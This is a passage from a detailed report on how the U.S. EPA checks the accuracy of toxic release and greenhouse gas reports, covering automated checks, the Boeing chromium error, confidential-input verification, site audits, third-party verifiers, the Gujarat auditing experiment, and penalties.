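The summer round is meant to keep errors out of the annual national summary. Staff look for the biggest increases and decreases since the previous year, the biggest releases to air or water, the biggest releases of chemicals that persist and build up in living things, and the facilities with the highest estimated risk to people nearby. The spring round covers narrower problems that vary from year to year. One test flags facilities that handle a large amount of a volatile chemical, such as a solvent, but report releasing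 almost none of it to the air. Another flags facilities that report exactly the same quantity in successive years, which suggests that someone copied the old form.

EPA also contacts facilities that filed last year but not this year, and it looks for facilities that report to other programs but not to the TRI. In *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis Are 99 Percent Complete* (2020), EPA's inspector general found that late reports were a very small part of the data. That finding concerns whether reports arrive in time for the annual summary, so it doesn't show that the numbers in them are correct.

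These checks work best at catching mistakes by first-time reporters. When electric utilities and some mines first had to report, for the 1998 reporting year, many filled in the forms incorrectly. EPA staff found the errors in a routine review and telephoned hundreds of facilities to explain the form, according to EHS Today's *EPA Explains Toxic Pollution Data Delay*. The agency delayed releasing the national data while it made these calls.

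TRI differs from the GHGRP mainly in what happens after EPA questions a report. A greenhouse gas reporter has to correct the error or demonstrate that there isn't one. TRI leaves more to the company. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, a page from January 2017, a facility that determines an error occurred may correct and resubmit the form. EPA could refer a serious case to a regional office for investigation. But because a TRI form doesn't include the calculation, staff who doubt a number start with little evidence to challenge it.

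### Boeing's chromium reports

Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon, makes metal parts for airliners. It reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air for 2015, 1,954 pounds for 2016, nearly twelve times as much, and 5,556 pounds for 2017. The figure stayed at about that level for two more years.

Hexavalent chromium is a potent carcinogen and trivalent chromium is not, but TRI forms combine the two. EPA's risk model therefore assumed that about a fifth of Boeing's chromium, or more than 1,100 pounds in 2017, was hexavalent. An older EPA survey found that chrome plating shops typically emitted about one pound of chromium a year.

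ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, found the numbers while using EPA data to map cancer risk from industrial air pollution. In its first, unpublished analysis, the plant made Portland one of the worst hot spots in the country. A reporter began investigating in spring 2021 and interviewed 39 people, including plant workers, none of whom had heard of a surge in emissions. Thousands of pages of permits, complaints and other public records didn't support the figures either.

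Boeing had reported a much lower figure to Oregon's environmental regulator, saying that the plant released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016. Oregon requires companies to submit the calculations behind their figures, and its engineers check them. The state gave the reporter Boeing's calculations, stack test results and data sheets for the materials. Five air quality scientists reviewed these records and agreed with the lower figure.

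The mistake was in Boeing's mass balance. Starting in 2016, the company counted all the chromium in the materials it bought without subtracting the chromium that ended up on the airplanes or in its pollution control equipment, which was most of it. After ProPublica's inquiries, Boeing confirmed that it had overstated its emissions and said it would amend its reports.

EPA told ProPublica that its staff had flagged the chromium releases and contacted the plant about the accuracy of certain data, and that the plant had said the data were accurate. EPA apparently did not follow up.

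The automatic check probably worked, since a comparison between years should flag a twelvefold jump, but the follow-up failed. If staff had asked for the worksheet, they would have had a good chance of seeing that it listed purchases and subtracted almost nothing. They could also have called the Oregon regulator. Boeing had given the contradictory figure to a state agency, whereas EPA's routine comparisons, as described in 2017, covered data that a facility had sent to other EPA programs.

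Boeing had nothing to gain from reporting thousands of pounds of pollution it hadn't released, yet it still gave a wrong answer to a direct question about its data. A company that deliberately understated its emissions would have had a much stronger reason to give the same answer.

### ProPublica's survey of 200 facilities

The Boeing case led ProPublica to check other reports before publishing its map. It tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk, to tell them this and ask them to confirm the releases they had reported for 2014 to 2018. Of the 109 that replied, 71 percent said their figures were correct and 29 percent found errors. Most of those that found errors sent EPA corrected forms at ProPublica's request, and some of the hot spots in the draft map shrank or vanished.

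Many of the causes were trivial. Companies said they had put a number in the wrong place, used the wrong calculation method, or reported the amount of a chemical they bought as the amount they released.

The survey doesn't show that 29 percent of all TRI reports contain errors, because ProPublica chose facilities whose reported emissions implied high risk. An accidental overstatement could get a facility selected, but a plant that reported a tenth of its true emissions would probably have been left out. The survey was therefore much better at finding overstatements than understatements, and it can't show which are more common in the TRI as a whole.

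About 32 of the 200 facilities found errors and 91 didn't answer, so the error rate could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of those 91 had made a mistake, to about 62 percent, if all of them had. That range assumes the companies that replied did so accurately. Some that confirmed their figures may have been wrong, as Boeing was when EPA asked, and ProPublica acknowledges that others may have lowered their estimates to avoid bad publicity.

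The survey is better evidence about EPA's checks than about the inventory as a whole. It covered the facilities with the highest apparent risk, and high risk is one of the things EPA says it looks for in its summer round. A few dozen of these facilities had errors in reports up to seven years old, which the companies themselves were able to find once a journalist asked.

### Plausible numbers and shared errors

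An error triggers a flag only if it makes a report look unusual, as missing entries, misplaced decimal points and sudden jumps do. The false entry of 460 million cubic feet for the boiler is only 8 percent below the true figure, and a factory's fuel use can easily change by that much with its orders or the weather. The error from counting a monthly gas bill twice could also pass for normal variation.

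EPA could tighten the year-to-year check to catch changes of 8 percent, but it would then have to query many plants that had only had a busy or slow year. The tighter check would still miss the underreporting if the manager had taken 8 percent off every year since the first report, because the reported figures would rise and fall by the same percentages as the true ones.

The warnings before submission could also help a dishonest reporter. Someone who wants to understate emissions can enter a low number, see whether a warning appears, and raise the number until it disappears. It is hard to know whether anyone does this, since a successful attempt leaves nothing for EPA to flag. EPA has presumably judged that helping thousands of honest reporters fix their mistakes is worth the risk, which seems reasonable given how many potential errors it found in the first two years.

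Errors shared by a whole industry are harder still to detect, because the reports from similar facilities used for comparison contain the same errors. For example, the TRI combines trivalent and hexavalent chromium in one figure. A plant that releases only trivalent chromium cannot indicate this on the form, so EPA's model treats some of its chromium as hexavalent. Error checks don't catch the problem because the plant has filled in the form correctly.

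The low default methane factor for gas engines has a similar effect on greenhouse gas reports outside the oil and gas industry. If one plant reported its engines' actual emissions while similar plants used the default, the statistical check would flag the more realistic figure.

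## Checking confidential data without collecting it

To redo a plant's arithmetic, EPA's software needs the fuel volumes, production figures and laboratory results the plant used. EPA calls these figures "inputs to emission equations", and many companies regard them as trade secrets. One input for cement makers is the monthly output of each kiln. A competitor who saw it could work out how close the plant was to full capacity and whether it could take on a large new order.

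EPA could not simply promise to keep the inputs to emission equations secret. It requires the reports under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets companies claim confidentiality for trade secrets but not for "emission data," which the public is entitled to see. EPA's regulations define emission data to include the information needed to determine how much a source emitted, and that seems to cover the inputs. As a result, EPA has a harder time withholding figures that matter more for checking a plant's emissions.

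### The dispute over inputs

In July 2010, EPA proposed to treat all the inputs as emission data, which the law requires it to publish. EPA's *Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements, and Confidentiality Determinations* (2014) explains that the agency therefore didn't examine whether publishing them would harm companies. Many companies objected to the proposal. Some later added that publishing figures on cost and output, which largely determine prices, could expose them to antitrust liability.

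The equation used to calculate emissions determines how much the published total reveals about a company's confidential data. If EPA publishes that a boiler emitted 27,220 metric tons of carbon dioxide from natural gas under Tier 1, anyone can divide by the standard 54.44 grams per cubic foot and find that it burned about 500 million cubic feet, so hiding the fuel figure achieves very little. But a petrochemical plant's emissions depend on the volume and carbon content of several raw materials and products, and nobody can recover those figures from the total.

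Figures that each look harmless can also reveal sensitive information when combined. EPA at first saw no problem with publishing nine inputs from nitric acid plants, as long as the plants didn't also report certain emission factors. After a commenter disagreed, EPA concluded that several years of these figures could show when a production line was losing efficiency or its equipment was wearing out.

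In December 2010, EPA asked for more evidence about the inputs in its *Call for Information* (2010) and began postponing the date for reporting them. The main postponement came in August 2011, in the Federal Register's *Change to the Reporting Date for Certain Data Elements* (2011), which gave companies until March 2013 to report some inputs and until March 2015 to report the rest. Companies still had to report their emissions, and Mondaq's *The Climate Report* (2011) noted that the proposed postponement would also require them to keep records of every input, ready for inspection.

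EPA used the time to assess whether each input was already public and, if not, whether publishing it would cause substantial competitive harm. Where it would, EPA looked for another way to calculate or check the emissions.

The resulting rule, published in October 2014, ended the reporting requirement for 378 sensitive inputs across 23 source categories and kept it for 151 others. Iron and steel makers no longer had to report 85 of the 86 inputs whose reporting had been postponed, while soda ash makers were excused from only 4 of 10.

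Oil and gas companies had to report all of their inputs, but EPA let them wait two years to report six inputs from some exploratory wells. If an exploratory well is the only one in its area, competitors could learn from early figures whether the company has found anything. That information loses much of its value with time, so a delay protects the company while EPA still gets the data.

EPA also required electric utilities to report their fuel inputs if a state commission sets their rates. These utilities generally have a local monopoly and already disclose fuel costs during rate-setting, so EPA saw no competitive harm. Independent power producers compete with one another, and EPA let them keep the same figures private.

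### How the inputs verification tool works

EPA built the inputs verification tool for the sensitive figures, and companies first used it for their 2014 reports. One commenter had argued that EPA should keep checking reports using only the other data, as it had during the postponement. EPA replied that this had given it some confidence in the reports, but that software with access to the inputs could check them much more precisely.

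The tool is part of e-GGRT, the reporting website. To report for the gas boiler, an engineer would log in, enter the information that EPA does collect, and then enter 500 million cubic feet of gas in the tool. The tool applies the Tier 1 equation and puts the result, 27,220 tons, into the annual report. The engineer can replace the result with another figure, but the tool records the change and any discrepancy so that EPA staff know to look into it.

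The tool also runs the usual checks on the inputs, such as whether each is within its expected range and consistent with related figures in the report.

The tool then produces a verification summary, which lists possible errors without giving the inputs. If the engineer had typed 500 billion cubic feet by mistake, the summary would show that the fuel volume was above the expected range, but not what the engineer had entered. The company can correct its entries before it submits the report. After submission, EPA can see the summary, the emissions figures and the rest of the report, but never the inputs. EPA added some reporting requirements to partly make up for losing access to them.

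The tool holds the inputs in encrypted memory on EPA's server and doesn't write them to a database or disk. It deletes them when the engineer logs out, closes the browser or leaves the site idle for too long (for example, 25 minutes), according to EPA's *Uploading XML submissions with an XML IVT File*, a help page for companies that upload data in bulk. To finish later, the engineer can download the inputs as a file and upload it again.

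The company must keep the final version of this file for five years after submitting the report, rather than the usual three. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2019), a compilation of the record-keeping rules, applies the longer period to all greenhouse gas records at a facility that must use the tool, including records for equipment the tool doesn't cover. Grogan-McCulloch explains that an inspector may need earlier years' inputs to judge whether this year's are reasonable. Because every company's file has the same format, the inspector can also rerun the calculations quickly.

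Some companies did not want this much protection. Landfill operators said they would have to use the tool for only one input, the amount of fuel they burned, which accounted for less than 1 percent of their industry's reported emissions. They offered to report the amount to EPA directly instead. EPA agreed and made the tool optional for most reporters that burn fuel, but those who report their inputs directly must first give up any claim to confidentiality.

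Other companies worried that the tool didn't protect them enough. Six commenters said the inputs were confidential business information, and most of them urged EPA to declare this formally. EPA refused, arguing that it would never possess the inputs, so they were not agency records and no disclosure law could require it to release them. The rule therefore avoided disclosure without deciding whether the inputs were emission data, which was the legal question that had started the dispute.

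### Where to store the inputs

In the 2013 memo, Grogan-McCulloch compares three designs that EPA had considered. The designs would perform similar calculations but differ in where the software runs and who stores the inputs.

The web tool that EPA chose runs on the agency's server, and the company saves the inputs. The tool fits into the existing reporting website, which already guides companies to the right equation. It can also check the inputs against the rest of the report, for example by comparing a petrochemical plant's monthly production, which is a confidential input, with the annual production it reports. The drawback for companies is that they have to manage the files, and if several people work on one report, they need to know which file is the latest.

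EPA could instead have stored the inputs in encrypted form, with only the company holding the key. Engineers could then have stopped and resumed without downloading anything, and several could have worked at once. But a company that lost its key would have had to enter everything again, and one with many plants would have had to share keys among many employees. Companies might also have been uneasy about EPA storing their secrets, even in a form it couldn't read. The design would probably also have weakened EPA's legal position, because it's harder for the agency to argue that it doesn't possess data stored on its own servers.

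Under the remaining design, companies would install a program on their own computers and send EPA only the summary. This offered the most privacy, since the inputs would never leave the company. But the program couldn't easily compare the inputs with the annual report, and EPA would have to maintain versions for different operating systems. Every new check would require thousands of companies to install an update, often with help from their IT departments.

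A program on the company's computer would also be easier to tamper with. A dishonest company could alter it to send EPA a summary showing no problems, whatever the inputs were. EPA controls the software that checks the data entered in the web tool, though the company still chooses what to enter.

Companies using the web tool must trust that EPA's server deletes their inputs. Eight commenters raised security concerns, including the risk that a system crash would leave data behind. EPA answered that a crash would destroy both the inputs and the key needed to decrypt them, and it let companies test the tool with made-up data before they had to use it.

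### False inputs

The tool confirms that the reported emissions follow from the inputs, but it can't confirm that the inputs are true. If the boiler's manager enters the false figure of 460 million cubic feet, the tool does the arithmetic correctly, finds the entry within the expected range, and sends EPA a summary with no flags.

EPA's follow-up plans depend on those flags. If staff can't resolve a flag by phone or email, they may visit the plant, and EPA describes two likely situations. If the calculation is right but an input is outside the expected range, inspectors would compare the input with other records, such as the daily readings behind a monthly average, and check the meter's calibration. If the reported emissions differ from the tool's result, inspectors would look for the cause, which EPA expects to usually be a math error. The false 460 million would not lead to either kind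 of visit.

In either case, EPA expects inspectors to examine the inputs at the plant and leave without copies. This protects the company, because disclosure laws could apply to any copies EPA held. But it also means EPA usually wouldn't build up a collection of inputs from the plants it visits.

Companies asked for more helpful error messages, so EPA agreed to have the summary give the expected range for any value that falls outside it. An engineer who has used the wrong units can now see the problem at once. But the change probably also made it easier to submit false data undetected, because a dishonest manager no longer has to find the limit by trial and error.

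Discarding the inputs also restricts which checks EPA can run later. Any check that uses them has to run while the engineer is logged in, with limits that EPA set in advance. Afterward, staff can't compare the carbon content that similar plants entered, or follow one plant's laboratory results over several years. If EPA thinks of a better check, it can't apply that check to old inputs without asking each company for its file or sending someone to look at the file.

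EPA also can't always be sure that the file an inspector sees is the one the company originally used. The inspector can check that the file produces the reported total, but when an equation has a dozen inputs, many combinations give the same answer. EPA could have detected a substitution by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With some random data mixed in to prevent guessing, the code would reveal nothing about the inputs. None of the three designs in Grogan-McCulloch's memo includes this step.

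### Trade secrets in the Toxics Release Inventory

The TRI largely avoids the dispute over inputs because companies don't send EPA their calculations. A facility normally reports even its production only as a ratio to the previous year's. A ratio of 1.1 means production rose by 10 percent. The ratio helps readers judge why releases went up without revealing how much the plant made.

The main trade secret a company can withhold from a TRI report is a chemical's identity. It must still report the quantities released and give the public a generic name that describes the type of chemical. Under EPCRA, it must also tell EPA the real name and show that it has kept the name secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that competitors couldn't readily identify the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone can petition EPA to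 review a trade secret claim, and Congress set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous claim.

EPA staff can check a TRI report using the chemical's real name, while the public sees only a generic one. Congress protected chemical names in the TRI statute. The Clean Air Act did not guarantee the same protection for greenhouse gas inputs, so the safest way for EPA to keep them secret was not to collect them.

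## Site audits and third-party verification

EPA's electronic checks would probably miss the boiler manager's false entry of 460 million cubic feet. An inspector at the plant could catch it by comparing the entry with the meter log or the gas supplier's bills. EPA has the power to inspect plants but can visit only a small share of them. California and the European Union instead require companies to hire outside firms to check their reports.

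### What a visit adds

Part 98 lets EPA verify greenhouse gas reports through periodic audits of selected facilities and any other credible evidence. It doesn't specify how many facilities EPA should audit. According to the eCFR text, the records a company must produce on request include its calculations, its monitoring plan, a list of every unit whose emissions it calculated, calibration results and maintenance logs for its meters, and the cause of each gap in the data.

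At the boiler plant, an auditor could compare the list of units with the equipment on the floor and notice the engines the manager forgot to list. The auditor could also ask whoever collects the fuel data how they do it and check the answer against the monitoring plan. A shift operator might mention that the meter was broken for most of March, although the report shows no missing readings.

But an audit can't expose a bad emission factor or find a plant that has never reported.

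### How many plants EPA visits

Grogan-McCulloch calculates in the 2013 memo that 100 visits a year would reach 1.25 percent of GHGRP reporters. At that rate, EPA would visit each plant about once every 80 years. The 100 visits are hypothetical, and EPA doesn't appear to have published how many GHGRP audits it has carried out. EPA's *How are emissions data verified* (2018), an answer to a common question from reporters, refers only to "a flexible and adaptive program of on-site auditing."

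The memo argues that EPA should run its electronic checks first and send inspectors where serious problems remain. That is a sensible use of a few inspectors, but it misses plants whose false figures look normal. Random visits could reach any reporting plant. With 100 visits a year, a plant would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years, which may not worry many managers. Random visits would also let EPA estimate how common errors are. If inspectors found errors at 20 of 100 randomly chosen plants, EPA could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 13 and 29 percent.

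EPA made about 70 TRI inspections in 1995 that checked data quality as well as failure to report, according to EPA's *Data Quality Program*, an appendix to its 1994 data release. About 21,500 facilities in the industries covered in 1995 filed reports for 1998, according to EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory Data Release Questions and Answers*. If a similar number filed in 1995, roughly one facility in 300 had such an inspection.

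### Instruments that nobody visits

Field checks have been scarce even where EPA has unusually good data. Large power plants must monitor sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide continuously for EPA's emissions trading programs. Every day, the plant tests its instruments with gas of a known concentration. It runs a more demanding version each quarter, and once or twice a year a test crew measures the stack gas by a separate method. The plant sends all the results to EPA, whose software screens them.

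The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) tested this screening. The auditors examined more than two years of data from 77 randomly selected generating units that monitored both sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. They checked whether the instruments had passed their tests, whether the reported results matched the supporting data, and whether plants had properly labeled readings from periods when an instrument failed. The screening worked as intended, and the few inaccuracies the auditors found did not affect whether the data met EPA's quality requirements.

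The auditors also concluded that screening alone can't fully establish that the data are valid, because someone has to confirm on site that the plant meets the monitoring requirements. Between 2016 and June 2018, EPA did this at 16 of more than 1,000 facilities. At that pace, it would take over 150 years to visit them all. State agencies weren't making up for the shortfall, since nine of the ten that the auditors contacted did no field audits.

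The report shows that EPA had little chance of finding out if a plant botched or made up a test and sent in plausible results, though it doesn't show that the instruments were wrong. EPA agreed to develop a shorter field audit that state and local inspectors could do while visiting a plant for another reason.

### What surveyors found at TRI plants

EPA has also used site visits to measure how accurate TRI reports are. It sent surveyors to plants to check reports for 1987 and 1988, and again in the 1990s to check reports for 1994 to 1996. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes the surveys as voluntary and confidential. Confidentiality probably made plants more candid, but a plant with something to hide could refuse to take part.

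To check reports for 1987, surveyors visited 156 facilities. They recalculated what each plant should have reported, using the data and estimation methods available to it, but didn't measure any pollution themselves. Their total for releases was only 2 percent higher than the plants had reported. More than three-quarters of the plants' individual estimates were within a factor of two of EPA's figure, but about 15 percent were off by a factor of ten or more. Overestimates and underestimates largely canceled out in the total, so the data were far more reliable for the group than for any one plant.

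The next survey covered 90 facilities in chemicals, petroleum refining and metal products, and the combined releases they reported for 1988 roughly matched the surveyors' figure. These comparisons can't reveal an error that the plant and the surveyor share, such as a bad emission factor. EPA estimated that plants without monitoring data could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred in their figures for leaks into the air and for complex wastewater.

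In the later surveys, surveyors also looked for missing forms. They calculated how much of each listed chemical a plant handled, worked out which chemicals needed a form, and compared that list with the forms the plant had filed, according to *Threshold Determinations*, a chapter of EPA's report on the 1994 and 1995 data. Plants correctly decided whether a form was needed for more than 90 percent of chemicals.

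That is less impressive than it sounds, because in four of the six industries most of the chemicals were below the threshold and didn't require a form. The last two columns of this table exclude those chemicals and are calculated from the survey's rounded percentages.

| Industry and year | Wrong decisions, as a share of all chemicals | Missing forms, as a share of forms owed | Unnecessary forms, as a share of forms filed |
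|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, 1994 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Inorganic chemicals, 1994 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Paint, 1994 | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Rubber and plastics, 1994 | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Paper, 1995 | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Organic chemicals, 1995 | 12% | 1% | 13% |

Paint makers failed to file about one in six of the forms they owed, although they judged 93 percent of their chemicals correctly. The figures for individual industries are uncertain because the surveyors recorded the causes of only 18 missing forms in total.

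In 10 of those 18 cases, the plant had overlooked the chemical. One paint maker reported its xylene but never read the safety data sheet, which showed that the product was 15 percent ethylbenzene, another listed chemical. A consultant for a plastics company prepared forms for the same chemicals every year and failed to notice that the plant now used enough toluene to require a form. EPA's software would have had trouble finding either mistake, because the evidence was in paperwork at the plants.

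Facilities filed some of the unnecessary forms out of caution. A paper mill calculated that it had used 9,700 pounds of chlorine, just under the 10,000-pound threshold, and filed anyway. An organic chemical plant whose xylene use had dropped below the threshold kept reporting because it feared that stopping might trigger an audit.

### Why EPA decided against outside verifiers

If EPA can't visit enough plants, it could require each company to hire an accredited outside firm to visit them. EPA considered this when it wrote the GHGRP rule in 2009 but decided to check the reports itself. Some companies later suggested outside verifiers as a way to avoid giving EPA their confidential inputs, but Grogan-McCulloch's memo concludes that EPA's reasons from 2009 still applied.

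One factor was cost, which EPA estimated at thousands of dollars per facility. Assuming $5,000 a year each, 8,000 reporters would pay a total of $40 million, about four times what EPA spends on the whole program.

Delay was another concern with third-party verification. Verifiers in existing programs usually took three to six months. If EPA had then spent four months on its own checks, the public would have gotten the data eight to ten months after the March deadline. In practice EPA has taken seven or eight months even without verifiers, so the wait could have been closer to a year.

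EPA also wanted to see all the data together. A verifier who works for three refineries can't tell whether one of them is unusual nationally. This is a good reason for EPA to keep its own checks, but it could also require verifiers. The memo's objection to doing both is that companies would have to answer two sets of questions, which might conflict.

Finally, EPA would have had to accredit verifiers and screen for conflicts of interest each time a company hired one. The memo treats this mainly as an administrative burden and says the system would take years to set up. But screening for unusual ties, such as a verifier that also sells the company consulting services, doesn't remove the ordinary conflict that arises when a company chooses and pays its own verifier. A verifier that finds too many errors may not be hired again, and outside assessors of AI companies can face the same conflict.

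### Verification in California and Europe

California's own greenhouse gas program requires companies that emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year to hire an outside firm, accredited by the state's Air Resources Board, to verify their reports. The firm must visit the site at least once every three years and can do a lighter review in between. It ranks the plant's emission sources by size and uncertainty, and focuses on the data most likely to contain a serious error. It can't give the report a clean approval if the remaining errors exceed 5 percent of emissions. The board reviews conflicts of interest, and a company must change firms after six years.

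In the EU emissions trading system, national bodies accredit the verifiers, and every covered plant needs a verified report each year. The error limit is 5 percent for most plants and 2 percent for those that emit more than 500,000 tons. If a plant has no satisfactory verified report, the authorities estimate its emissions conservatively, so the plant gains little by delaying.

The case for paying verifiers is stronger in these programs because a company has to surrender one allowance for every ton it emits, so each reported ton costs money. The boiler manager's false entry would hide about 2,180 tons, which at 70 euros per allowance would save the company more than 150,000 euros a year. A verifier who read the gas bills should find the error, which at 8 percent is above the limit. Under the GHGRP, the same false entry would save the company nothing directly.

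EPA can check the power plants in its own emissions trading programs without outside verifiers because it has hourly stack readings. Most factories in the California and EU programs calculate their emissions from fuel and materials, so verification depends more on someone examining the underlying records.

### The Gujarat experiment

Verifiers chosen and paid by the companies they check can be very unreliable, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with high pollution potential had been required to have a yearly outside audit since 1996. An auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

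Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify those who filed false reports. But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

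The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran for two years. The researchers randomly put about half the plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
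- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the worst quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The checks showed that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as meeting the pollution standard, many of them just below the limit. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

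Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not control their pay. The improvement therefore didn't come just from hiring more honest or more competent auditors.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could now identify them.

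The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some nonexperimental evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting further in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could accept the higher pay and still take a bribe. Repeat checks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

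Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere, and greenhouse gas verifiers in California or Europe may well do better. Nobody could later check a reading that a Gujarat auditor invented, whereas a boiler's fuel use can be checked against bills. California and the EU also supervise their verifiers more closely than Gujarat did. But Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited repeat business and could remove them, and its audits were still badly unreliable. A regulator that relies on those protections should have some of the verifiers' work repeated to check its accuracy.

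Having the regulator repeat a sample of each verifier's checks would take fewer inspectors than visiting every plant. If 100 firms verified all 8,000 GHGRP reports, three unannounced repeat checks per firm each year would take 300 visits. Most plants would still go years without a government inspection, but every verifier would know that the regulator was going to recheck some of its work each year.

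## Certification, corrections and penalties

An inspector who catches the boiler manager's false entry still needs a way to hold someone legally responsible for it, and in both programs that responsibility starts with a signature.

### The signature

Each facility or supplier in the GHGRP has exactly one designated representative, who certifies, signs and submits its reports. The owners and operators choose the representative through a binding agreement and register their choice with EPA at least 60 days before the first report is due. Under eCFR's *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative*, whatever the representative does or fails to do binds every owner, even if a private agreement between them provides otherwise. A new representative is also bound by the old one's submissions, so a company can't disown a bad report by replacing the person who signed it.

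The representative certifies "under penalty of law" that they have personally examined the report. They also certify, after asking the people mainly responsible for gathering the information, that it is true, accurate and complete, but only "to the best of my knowledge and belief." A representative can sign honestly if the boiler manager says the plant burned 460 million cubic feet of gas and they have no reason to doubt it, but a representative who never asked anyone has signed a false statement.

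Part 98 doesn't require the representative to hold any particular rank, but for the TRI, Congress required a senior official who manages the people completing the form to sign it. That official certifies that the amounts are accurate based on reasonable estimates, using the data available to whoever prepared the form, so an official can sign truthfully even if a figure later proves wrong by a factor of ten.

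### Violations and maximum penalties

Any breach of Part 98 violates the Clean Air Act. The rule's examples are failing to report, collect the necessary data, monitor and test continuously, keep records, or use the prescribed calculation methods. EPA can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. If the gas bills show that the boiler burned 500 million cubic feet but the company based its calculation on 460 million, the company is liable whether the manager lied or misread the meter.

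The TRI rule, as it appears in CustomsMobile's *Compliance and enforcement*, makes a company liable for violating any of the program's requirements. Violations include a missing form, a late form, missing records and an unreasonable estimate. Each chemical needs its own form, so a plant that overlooks four chemicals has committed four violations.

Under both laws, each day can count as a separate violation. eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* gives these limits:

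| Type of case | Maximum per violation per day |
|---|---|
| GHGRP, in court | $124,426 |
| GHGRP, imposed by EPA itself | $59,114, up to $472,901 in total |
| TRI | $71,545 |

Congress originally set all three daily limits at $25,000, and they normally rise each year with inflation. The current limits date from January 2025. The White House Office of Management and Budget canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the October 2025 price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

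EPA can impose a Clean Air Act penalty without going to court, but it must first get the Justice Department's agreement if the total exceeds the cap or the violation began more than a year earlier. Reporting violations often go undetected for more than a year, so many of these cases require that agreement.

### When a false figure is a crime

Knowingly reporting a false figure is a crime. Under a general federal statute, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The Clean Air Act also makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a required report or knowingly fail to file one, with a prison term of up to two years for a first conviction. EPCRA has no equivalent offense for TRI forms, so prosecutors would have to use the general statute.

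It is hard to prove that someone knew a report was false. The gas bills would show that the boiler report was wrong, but a prosecutor would also need evidence of knowledge, such as an email in which the manager asked for a lower number. The manager could be guilty even though someone else signed the report, because causing another person to submit a false statement is also a crime.

### The refrigerant importers

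EPA has publicized a group of GHGRP cases against importers of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases used as refrigerants in most air conditioners and refrigerators. As suppliers, importers report the potential emissions of all the gas they import, so a small amount can put them over the threshold. R-410A, a common air-conditioner refrigerant, has about 2,090 times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide, so an importer can reach the threshold with 12 metric tons of it, or roughly a thousand cylinders.

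EPA (2023) announced settlements in March with three importers that had failed to report: Artsen Chemical America ($247,601), Harp USA ($275,000) and the IGas Companies ($382,473). It said it was pursuing several others. By September 2025, EPA's *Enforcement of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* listed six settlements with HFC importers and 14 notices of violation, half of them to companies in the IGas group. The page covers only HFC importers, so it isn't a count of all GHGRP enforcement.

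Artsen, a New Jersey company, missed the deadlines for its 2016 through 2020 reports and filed all five on May 6, 2021. EPA issued its *Notice of Violation* (2022) ten months later, and the settlement took effect in January 2023. If each report is counted separately, the five were a combined 3,833 days late. At today's maximum daily court penalty, that comes to about $477 million. Artsen paid about $49,500 per report. The daily maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay, but it gives EPA a strong position in negotiations.

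EPA also used a computer model to estimate what Artsen had gained by not reporting. According to EPA's *In re Artsen Chemical America, LLC* (2023), the estimate was less than $5,000, and the agency chose not to pursue that amount. The penalty was therefore at least 50 times the estimated gain.

EPA did not explain in either document how it learned of the missing reports. But Artsen filed them before EPA sent its notice, possibly for a commercial reason. A law passed in December 2020 limits HFC imports and requires importers to hold allowances, which EPA has allocated largely based on each company's past imports. EPA was preparing the first allocation in spring 2021, and an importer with no past reports on file would have found it harder to claim a share.

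The evidence is clearer for Oldach Associates, a Puerto Rico distributor. EPA's *In re Oldach Associates, LLC* (2025) cites two customs entries from December 2021 totaling 19,323 kilograms of R-410A. Multiplying by the gas's warming factor gives about 40,337 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, well above the threshold. Oldach's report for that year was due in March 2022 and arrived in May 2023. Its report for 2022 was about two months late. Oldach settled for $427,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, but that sum also covers importing HFCs without allowances and failing to file other import reports, so it doesn't show the penalty for late greenhouse gas reports alone.

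Customs records list importers and quantities without depending on anyone reporting to the GHGRP, so EPA can use them to find importers that failed to report. EPA has no equivalent list for most missing reports, such as that of a factory that forgets to count its gas engines.

### Fixed penalties for small cases

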